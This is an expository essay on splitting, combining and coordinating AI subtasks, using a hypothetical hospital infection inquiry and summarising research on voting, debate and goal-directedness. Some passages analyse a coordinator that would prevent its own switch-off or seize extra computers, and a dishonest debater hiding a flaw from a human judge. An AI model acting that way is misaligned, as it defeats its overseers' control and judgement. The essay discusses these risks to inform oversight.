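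Relay programming is closer to the hospital's problem, because nobody planned the turns in advance. Each programmer had to work out from the notes what the group had tried and what to do with the next ten minutes. In effect, the programmers took turns as coordinator, and only the notes carried over between turns. A programmer who wrote "this approach is too slow" saved the next one from repeating it, but the group lost any promising idea that a programmer ran out of time to write down.

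## Combining partial results

In Ought's relay experiment, nobody had to combine separate results because each programmer continued working on the same code. Most ways of dividing a task produce separate results that somebody has to combine into one answer. This work, called integration, includes joining results that fit together, settling conflicts between results, noticing that the original split was wrong, and deciding that the work is done.

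### What a rule can do

Combining partial results mostly requires an agreed format. If twelve wards each count their infections, a program can put the counts in one table and add them up. The program doesn't need a definition of an infection, because whoever split the task by ward also decided how to combine the results.

Conflicting results are harder to combine. Suppose the hospital's coding audit dismisses 40 of the extra infections as products of the new rule, but the laboratory has grown harmful bacteria from 25 of those 40 wounds. Both results may be correct, because a wound can carry bacteria without meeting the official definition of an infection. Believing the laboratory would settle the conflict, and would be a good rule if people already knew that the laboratory was more reliable on such questions, but here the two groups may have counted different things. Which count to use depends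 on why the board asked. It needs the official definition to compare the hospital with others, but it may care more about the bacteria if it wants to protect patients.

A program can detect some signs of a bad split. If coding explains 50% of the rise, sicker patients explain 10% and the other subtasks explain nothing, the program can subtract and report that 40% is unexplained, but the subtraction doesn't show what the missing subtask is. Other bad splits leave no gap. For example, the explanations might add up to 100% only because two teams counted the same patients.

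The coordinator can easily tell when the work is done if the finished product can be tested, as a computer program often can. Without a test, it can stop when every subtask has come back or when the money runs out, but neither rule shows that the board has its answer. A probable cause may be enough if the remedy is to change a cleaning product, but the board would want much better evidence before closing two operating theatres.

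### Merging and arbitration in software

*AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that integrates results almost entirely by rule. One language model splits a task into subtasks and lists which depend on which. Other models do the subtasks, and the software then scores the results for consistency by averaging the similarity between the embeddings of each pair. If the score is above a threshold, a model merges the results. Otherwise, another model, the arbiter, tries to resolve the conflicts. If the arbiter's answer also scores too low, the software raises its estimate of how tightly the subtasks are coupled and arranges the work differently. After at most five retries, a single lead agent takes over. Yu reports that 94% of tasks needed no more than two rounds.

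Proper merging seems to be worth the effort. The full system solved 52.6% of a set of real software bugs, and 47.1% when Yu joined the results end to end instead of merging them. The experiments used small models that were already old in 2026, so the size of the gain may be different with stronger ones.

Yu acknowledges that the score measures similarity of meaning and can't guarantee logical consistency. "The strain survives the disinfectant" and "the strain does not survive the disinfectant" are about the same things in nearly the same words, so they could well score as consistent. The stopping rule guarantees that the process ends, because the lead agent eventually decides, but the lead agent may be wrong. Retrying doesn't directly address a bad split, since the software first reroutes the subtasks it already has. Yu lists among the system's limits that a poor decomposition spreads errors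 to every later phase.

### How errors add up

Integration also has to handle ordinary mistakes in the parts, which accumulate over a chain of steps, as they did in Ought's arguments about film reviews. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all succeed is about 0.37. A majority vote among three workers at each step triples the work but raises that chance to about 0.97.

But the coordinator has to hold a vote after each step. If the three workers each did all 100 steps and voted only on the final result, each would be right with probability 0.37, and at least two would be right with probability about 0.30, which is worse than relying on one worker. Splitting a task finely therefore lets somebody catch an error before the next step builds on it, an advantage that the previous section's count of dependencies left out.

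These figures assume independent errors, as before. If the three workers share some of their errors, while each still errs on 1% of steps, the gain shrinks:

| Portion of errors shared by all three workers | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| One tenth | 0.88 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| Four fifths | 0.45 |
| All | 0.37 |

Voting loses most of its benefit when half the errors are shared. Even an unlimited number of voters would raise the figure only from 0.60 to about 0.61. Voters may well share errors if they are copies of one language model, or three auditors who learned from the same manual.

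Voting cannot correct a wrong split, just as it cannot correct an error that every voter shares. If nobody has listed the disinfectant as a subtask, the hospital could pay three teams to do each of the other five and get five very reliable results, but none of the votes would be about the disinfectant.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting and voting to an extreme using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models asked to produce the whole sequence in one go had managed puzzles of five or six disks, at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

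The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Every call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. The model returned a move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

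For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If p is 0.999, roughly the accuracy the researchers found for shorter answers, the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is practically zero if the software accepts the first answer it gets, about 0.35 with a lead of two votes, and about 0.999 with a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more voting.

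The software also threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model's answers tend to get longer when its reasoning goes wrong, and that answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. The full run finished without any errors.

Shared errors did appear, though a preliminary test had shown none. In that test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print as examples, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the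 top one and moved the wrong disk. Luckily, these answers recorded the resulting position in two different ways. The software required exact matches, so the votes for the wrong move were split between two candidates.

The researchers supplied the decomposition by defining a step as one move and writing the strategy into every prompt. They did this to test whether models reliably carry out a plan ("execution") without also testing whether models can find one ("insight"). They mention that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so a model could perhaps have supplied the plan here, although this is a famous puzzle with published solutions.

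The puzzle also makes integration unusually easy. The system joins the moves in the order the calls made them and settles any conflict by vote. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, so an earlier call can't leave out something it depends on. The work is done when all the disks are on the third peg. The hospital has no such complete description of its situation. It would also have trouble counting votes, because two investigators who agree will rarely write identical reports. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this makes the vote depend on judgement again and adds another source of errors.

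A smaller experiment in the same paper used voting to choose the split itself. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some calls proposed ways to break the multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, and other calls voted on the proposals. The software then handled each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth. As the researchers increased the number of votes, accuracy rose to 100% on the five-digit problems and about 95% on the six-digit ones.

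Voting can protect against a bad split if somebody proposes a good one and the voters can recognise it. Both are fairly likely for multiplication, because arithmetic determines exactly how the parts recombine and every valid split gives the same product. Different ways of splitting the hospital's question may lead to different answers, and the voters can't choose a split that nobody has proposed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or whether finding the split would take too much computing.

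### Summaries of summaries

In the Hanoi experiment, nothing was lost between steps. An older OpenAI experiment more closely resembles an organisation, where each level passes a shortened account to the next. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. At every level, it also saw as many summaries of earlier parts of the story as would fit.

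The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen in training. People who had read a book rated its summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5, and slightly more than 5% scored 6, as some human summaries did. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

The final summaries kept many of the important events but tended to read like lists. For example, the model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with his election in 2008 and goes through the healthcare law, an oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The best human summary covers his upbringing, the strain politics put on his marriage, and his hope that a good campaign could loosen the hold of America's racial past.

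Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. The training method may have contributed, since raters compared each summary only with the text it condensed and could give a good rating to one that faithfully repeated a mistake.

Splitting a book into pieces lost some information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing details that matter only later, as in a mystery novel, and themes that build up through many small hints. If resentment grows a little in every chapter, each hint may be too minor for its chapter's summary, and then none of them reach the model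 that writes the final summary. Moving the boundaries between pieces also changed the summaries significantly.

The lower-level summaries kept some information that the final summary lost. A separate model answered questions about the stories better with the summaries one level below the top than with the final one. This is unsurprising because those summaries are longer, but it suggests that a coordinator should keep the partial results and go back to them. Wu and colleagues point out that a reader can trace a doubtful statement down through the levels to the original text.

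This result is now mainly of historical interest, because later models can read an entire novel at once instead of in 200 pieces. But a hospital group's records for a year are much longer than a novel, and whoever reports on them to the board will still have to leave things out. Wu and colleagues thought a system might learn where to split a text instead of following a fixed rule, but doubted that this would help with a theme spread thinly over a whole book.

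### Sound steps and a false conclusion

A coordinator might check every part of a combined argument, find nothing wrong, and still accept a false conclusion. Researchers have studied a version of this problem in debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One supports its answer by splitting it into smaller claims, the other attacks one of those claims, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

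In a debate, the judge sees only one path through the argument because the full argument would be too long. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is too long for the system to write out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard smaller ones, so that the opponent can't find the false claim even if both sides know there is one. This obfuscated arguments problem had already appeared in earlier experiments without anyone setting out to produce it.

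Similarly, an auditor may know from an empty bank account that a firm's books are false but be unable to find the false entry, because every invoice looks in order. If an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same to that judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different procedure. One system, the prover, splits the question into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument has a flaw that neither system can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many claims, and the prover can't reliably show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable.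 The burden of the hidden flaw therefore falls on the prover, which made the argument.

The drawback is that some correct arguments fail too. An honest prover can win only with a stable decomposition, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion to 37%. A conclusion that needs only two of three independent lines of evidence to hold is more stable. If each line is 90% likely to hold, the conclusion is 97% likely, and if each falls to 85%, the conclusion is still 94% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with software tests, where no single test proves that a program works but good coverage makes it likely.

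The paper's main theorem depends on stated assumptions. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability. The theorem also requires the prover to find a stable decomposition, and some problems may not have one that anyone can find efficiently.

A coordinator can run into the same difficulty even when everyone is honest. The hospital's board might receive a recommendation based on twenty findings from six teams, with each finding approved by experts in its field. If the recommendation depends on all twenty being true, the board has much less reason to trust it than to trust any one finding. The coordinator could ask for independent lines of evidence instead, but it has to do so before dividing the work or request more work afterwards.

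### A question nobody was assigned

Even if every finding is true and the coordinator keeps them all, the answer may be missing. Suppose the hospital's laboratory identifies the strain behind most of the extra infections as a common bacterium that lives in water. The disinfectant kills it easily, so the laboratory sees no sign of a resistant strain and reports that the product works. The records office counts infections by theatre and month, as asked, and finds no theatre that stands out. An analyst there notes in a footnote that an unusual number of the infected patients had surgery on a Monday.

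Both reports are correct. One rules out the disinfectant and the other rules out the individual theatres, so each seems to close a line of inquiry. But someone who reads both has reason to ask what happens to the hospital's water at weekends, though none of the six pieces of work was about plumbing. Bacteria can grow in water that stands in little-used pipes, and surgeons wash their hands in that water on Monday morning.

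A procedure that only merged the reports would probably miss this. The reports don't conflict, so an arbiter would have nothing to settle, and repeating each study three times and taking a vote would confirm both. A program designed to stop once every subtask had returned a result would stop here, and the summary might omit the footnote about Mondays.

The coordinator could routinely check whether each pair of reports raises a new question when read together. Six reports make 15 pairs, which is manageable, and a language model that read both reports in full might well identify the pipes. For 200 reports there would be 19,900 pairs. Software can work through that many, but the main problem is that the check would return a long list, because most pairs of reports about one hospital will raise some question. The list might include whether the Monday patients were older, whether weekend staff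 code infections differently, and whether the water supplies the kitchens too. The hospital can investigate only a few of these. To choose the pipes, somebody has to judge that they are more likely than the other items to explain why patients are being infected, which is what the board wanted to know.

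## What "goal-directed" could mean for a coordinator

A coordinator might send someone to test the hospital's little-used pipes because the test would probably explain the infections. This makes it goal-directed in a weak sense, since it chooses an action for its expected result. But people who worry about goal-directed AI systems usually mean something stronger, such as a system that would keep pursuing its aim after the board had lost interest. Drexler's model allows a coordinator that plans one inquiry and stops, but one with lasting aims would be much closer to the agent he wanted to do without.

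### From a build script to an animal

A rule-following coordinator carries out a fixed procedure without choosing actions for their expected results. One example is a build script, which compiles the parts of a program in a set order and joins them into a finished product. It is a coordinator because it hands out jobs and combines the results. It runs tests after compiling because a programmer included that step, and it would still run them if they stopped catching errors.

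A task-directed coordinator chooses actions for their expected results on one assigned job, and stops when the job ends. A contractor refitting an operating theatre books the electrician before the plasterer, because otherwise new plaster would have to be removed to run the cables. If the walls turn out to be removable panels, the contractor changes the order. To distinguish this kind of coordinator from a build script, one could change what an action does, tell the coordinator, and see whether it acts differently.

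A standing goal is one that a system keeps across jobs and pursues without a time limit. For example, the founder of a firm may turn down a profitable order this year to train staff for later years. Nothing in the theatre job gives the contractor a reason to do the same. Real contractors sometimes do prepare for later jobs, because they have careers and a career is a standing goal, but the contractor in this example is only someone doing one job. To test whether a coordinator has a standing goal, one can make available an action that is useless for the present job but would help with later ones, and see whether the coordinator takes it without being told to.

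A system has concerns of its own if outcomes matter to it because it has something at stake. An animal, for example, has to divide its day among feeding, resting and watching for predators, and it may die if it divides the day badly. The test for such concerns is to offer the system a better replacement. Software whose only standing goal was to make a firm prosper should accept a better manager in its place, since the firm would gain. An animal gains nothing from being replaced by one that is better at finding food. The test isn't conclusive, because software programmed with the standing goal of keeping itself running would refuse the replacement even if it had nothing at stake.

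These four grades are not a scale of ability. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that vary by degree: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. It has its life at stake but, unlike the contractor, cannot plan.

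A coordinator could equally be an excellent planner with no goal that outlasts the job. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They add that agency does not require this limit, since people and animals revise their final goals.

### Acting up to a date and acting without one

The difference between the contractor and the founder can be written as a difference between two sums. Let u(t) be the value of what happens on day t, measured by the coordinator's goal. A coordinator with a deadline on day T chooses the plan that maximises the expected value of

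u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T).

A coordinator with a standing goal maximises the expected value of

u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + …

with no last term. This second sum can be infinite, which makes plans hard to compare, so theorists often multiply the value of day t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Later days then count a little less than earlier ones.

The deadline affects whether a coordinator should gather resources before starting work. Suppose it can complete one unit of work a day, or instead spend the first 30 days acquiring more computers and then complete three units a day.

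| Length of job | Work done by starting at once | Work done by acquiring computers first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 40 | 30 |
| 45 days | 45 | 45 |
| 90 days | 90 | 180 |
| 365 days | 365 | 1,005 |

The computers are worth acquiring only if the job lasts more than 45 days. In general, if acquiring resources takes d days and multiplies daily output by m, it is worthwhile when T is greater than md/(m − 1). With no end date and no discounting, it is always worthwhile in the end, however long the delay. With a daily discount factor of γ, it is worthwhile when mγᵈ is greater than 1. In the example, acquiring the computers would still be worthwhile if each day counted 1% less than the day before, but a discount of 5% would rule it out, much as a deadline can.

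Shah and Ngo argued over this in 2019, when they discussed Ngo's criticisms of the services model. Ngo had written that AI services aren't rational agents. Shah replied that a service can be approximately rational in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern if its utility function is bounded. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

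Rationality of this kind implies very little about goals. Drexler points out that a system meets the conditions if it never acts or if it values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also meets them, because it has no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first. A translation program can meet them too, however much knowledge and reasoning it uses.

Ngo then asked what a service would do if it could seize many more resources and use them to serve its bounded utility function. Leaving them alone would be irrational by the standard of that function, but seizing them would seem rather unsafe and would hardly fit Drexler's description of a service as using bounded resources. Shah conceded that the service would seize them, but he hoped there would be no way to seize a great many resources and use them productively before time ran out. He clarified that by "bounded" he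 meant a limit on time, not a cap on utility.

Shah was right to prefer the time limit. A coordinator whose score could never exceed 100 might still take over extra machines to raise its chance of a full score from 99% to 99.9%.

Whether his hope is reasonable depends on the job and on how quickly a system can acquire resources. In the example, it holds for 40 days but fails for 90, roughly the three months the hospital's board allowed. If acquiring the computers took an hour instead of 30 days, it would save time on any job longer than an hour and a half. But extra computers don't make bacteria grow faster, so while the inquiry waits for laboratory cultures, m is close to 1 and seizing computers gains almost nothing. A time limit therefore protects well when work waits for people or physical processes, but much less when the work is mostly computation.

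Besides limiting objectives in time, Drexler wants to limit them in space and scope, with penalties for using resources and for unintended effects on people. On the 90-day job, a penalty of more than 90 units for the extra computers would outweigh their benefit. But somebody has to set that penalty, and it works only if the objective counts seized computers as well as purchased ones.

The deadline also has to be part of the goal. Suppose the board gives a coordinator the standing goal of reducing infections and plans to switch it off after 90 days. Infections after day 90 still count towards the goal, so the coordinator has a reason to prevent the switch-off or to leave something running afterwards. If the goal ends on day 90, the coordinator has no such reason. But it also has no reason to save any of the laboratory's samples for next year's inquiry, and using them all up is the kind of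 side effect that Drexler's extra costs would have to cover.

### Recognising a goal from outside

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists several accounts of what makes something an agent. One is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. This account fits the contractor, whose next move is easy to guess from what would get the theatre finished, better than it fits a build script, which is easier to predict from its code. But it also covers a thermostat, which few people would call a planner, because supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees is a useful way to predict what it does.

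Another account comes from Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), which is much more demanding. Ngo names six traits of a goal-directed system:

- self-awareness
- planning
- consequentialism, or choosing plans by their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or a long time ahead
- coherence, or working as a whole towards one plan
- flexibility, or changing the plan as circumstances change

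The hospital's coordinator clearly needs planning, consequentialism and flexibility. It also needs some coherence, or its subtasks will work against each other. It doesn't obviously need much scale, since the inquiry covers one hospital group for three months. Scale is also the trait that best separates the founder from the contractor, so it seems a coordinator could have most of the traits of a goal-directed system without having a standing goal. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo had a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they did, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation.

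Under their own definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. They illustrate this with a mouse choosing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

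An experimenter can now change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Going left becomes the better choice, again by 0.7 to 0.3. If the mouse switches to the left after enough trials to learn about the change, its choice depended on what the action would achieve. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

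The thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy by rewarding good results. Training can adapt the policy to a changed world, but the policy is frozen once training ends and generally stops adapting.

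A language model working as a coordinator may be less rigid than this. Its parameters are also frozen, but it can produce a different plan without retraining if somebody adds to its prompt that the laboratory has closed. It would then pass the test by itself, at least for changes that somebody can describe to it.

The contractor and the founder both pass, so passing this test doesn't show that a coordinator has a standing goal. Testing for that would mean changing only the effects that come after the present job. If both learned that training staff now would no longer help next year, only the founder would change plans.

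### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. If attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, the improvement in prediction can serve as a measure. They begin with a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function U. For every level of success that a system could have at U, they find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of imaginary agents with the same goal, from hopeless to perfect. They then pick the one whose choices best predict what the real system does, and compare it with random guessing:

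MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π is the real system's policy. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each decision, D is the action the system takes, x is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of actions available. The maximum is over all the imaginary agents π′, and the expectation E is over what the real system does.

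Their example is again a mouse with two possible actions, but without ice, and it can see which side the cheese is on. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-predicting imaginary agent also does so 80% of the time. The expected logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing, it is log ½, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other scores:

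| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly for goal-directedness as one that always finds it, because neither behavior is likely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would distinguish the two.

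The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. It adds up over decisions, so a coordinator that makes 100 two-way choices and gets 80% right scores about 19, while one that makes ten and gets them all right scores about 7. The score is also lower when the goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, enlarging the target area in a small simulated world lowered the score of the best policy for reaching it, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. A coordinator given only easy jobs could therefore have a strong goal and a low score.

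A high score doesn't rule out a fixed rule either. A build script that always did the useful thing on the sampled jobs would score as well as the contractor, because the score only measures behaviour under the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's, which change those conditions, might separate true goals from coincidental ones.

The measure also doesn't easily reveal a standing goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. If a founder's decisions affect next year's expansion only through the cash she has in December, she will therefore seem at least as intent on having the cash as on expanding. A contractor hired to raise cash by December could get the same score. The proof is reassuring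 because observers don't have to wait decades for signs of a long-term goal, but a short-term goal would produce the same signs.

Someone also has to choose the goals to test for. If a coordinator is working towards an outcome that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model with its own text as the goal. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is practical for a simulated mouse but impossible for a hospital.

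### Language models with blocks and mazes

A weak system with a firm goal can perform worse than a strong one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. The researchers, who include Shah, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

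(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so a careful builder would repeat them. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model measured a single block, and used the result to estimate how tall a tower it could build. If random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability gives 17 cm, and the model achieves 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

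They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably repeat its measurements, but it measured each block only once and built poorly matched towers. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models kept roughly the same ranking from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

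For a coordinator, this is almost the opposite of the usual worry. A model that accepted the hospital's first set of infection figures because checking them was only a step towards the report would be dangerous because it made too little effort. Everitt and colleagues caution that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could compete with the goal in the prompt. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

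Poor results can also come from a mistaken picture of the situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved towards a goal square in simple mazes that it could see in full as text. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one.

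Many of the mistakes therefore look like sensible moves on an imprecise map. Some of them must match the map by chance, since the model had only four moves to choose from. Attempts to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity also had little success, so it has not been established that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

Another of their experiments tested whether the model kept to the goal in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress. A coordinator might likewise order an airflow study just because reports on hospital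 infections often contain one.

Both studies gave a model one job and measured how well it pursued the goal in the prompt. Their results suggest that language models are task-directed, though imperfectly. Neither study offered a model anything that would be useful only after the job ended, so they provide no evidence for or against standing goals.

### Goals of parts and goals of wholes

We could judge each service reliably and still not know what the collection does. Drexler argues that a system of rational agents need not act as one agent, contrary to a common assumption. There is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and in game theory, rational agents can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Services may also compete for a job or criticise each other's proposals, which benefits the client. A client can consult one service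 without its rival, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent.

A voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century illustrates his point. Suppose three services rank the options for the next step in the hospital's inquiry.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Audit | Genomes | Inspection |
| Laboratory | Genomes | Inspection | Audit |
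| Theatres | Inspection | Audit | Genomes |

Each ranking is consistent, but by two votes to one, the group prefers the audit to the genomes, the genomes to the inspection, and the inspection to the audit. No utility function fits these preferences, because the audit would need a higher number than itself. The group therefore has no consistent goal, even though each service has one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. For example, if the first vote is between the audit and the genomes, the audit wins and then loses to the inspection.

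The reverse can also happen. Suppose the hospital group has 100 coordinating services, each handling one inquiry and then stopping. Ten of them habitually recommend further investigation. Every year, the budget office drops the 50 services that brought in the least follow-up work and replaces them with copies of the other 50. The ten become 20, then 40, then 80, and after four years all 100 services recommend further investigation. No service has a goal beyond its own inquiry, and the budget office only follows a rule, but the collection behaves as if its goal were to grow.

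It would also pass Kenton's test. If the office began to favour services that wrote short reports, after a few years the collection would write short reports, even if no single service had changed. As with the thermostat, the part that adapts is the process that produces the services.

A written record can have a similar effect. In Drexler's independent trials, each planner can stop when its plan is ready. But if every planner begins by reading a file with instructions to keep infections falling and to continue from the last plan, the successive planners together pursue a standing goal that none of them has individually.

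Drexler grants that combinations of services could implement the behaviour of a single agent, and that evolutionary pressure might produce troublesome agents without anyone intending it, but he claims that this doesn't have to happen. Critics of his open agency model reply that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Chai and Railton likewise allow that an organised group of agents may itself be capable of agency.

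The reply shows that dividing a system into parts doesn't rule out a standing goal, but it doesn't refute Drexler's argument, since examples of groups that defend their aims don't prove that every group will. A corporation keeps pursuing profit when its staff change because owners dismiss managers who neglect profit, and managers hire and promote people who serve that aim. A collection of AI services could have similar arrangements in its funding rules, its shared records and the way developers select new versions.

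The hospital's board would therefore have to test the coordinator together with its records and funding. It could close the inquiry, start an unrelated job with the same records and budget rules, and see whether requests for more infection studies kept arriving.

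## Judging what matters in a new problem

A coordinator with no standing goal could still be useless to the hospital's board if it couldn't tell what mattered. The group's records contain millions of facts, including the age of the pipes, the canteen menu and the day of every operation. Someone has to pick out the audit and the count, or the strains and the disinfectant, from everything else and decide that they belong together.

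Much depends on what a coordinator leaves out, because the number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of considerations. There are 203 ways to sort six considerations into groups of any size, 115,975 ways to sort ten, and about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty. A coordinator who cuts twenty considerations down to the right six has therefore ruled out nearly all the possible divisions before comparing any. But if the water supply is among the fourteen left out, a good division of the remaining six won't help.

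Philosophers call the difficulty of judging what matters in a new situation the frame problem. Some conclude that only a being with something at stake can make that judgment. If they are right, Drexler's bounded services would need a coordinator that has something at stake.

### The frame problem

The frame problem takes its name from a narrower puzzle in logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formulas, so that a program could deduce what would happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the obvious formulas don't specify what each action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program has one formula for how painting an object changes its colour and another for how moving an object changes its position. It still can't deduce that a box painted blue and then moved to the garden is blue, because nothing rules out that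 moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add formulas for the properties that each action leaves unchanged, almost 100,000 of them for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers later found ways to state, as a single general rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the technical puzzle is now more or less solved.

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, uses the name "frame problem" for a broader problem and illustrates it with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but failed to infer that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't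 change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the thousands it must ignore when the bomb goes off.

Dennett concludes that an intelligent system must ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. A hospital coordinator built like Dennett's second robot might spend its budget proving that a new disinfectant doesn't affect the car park.

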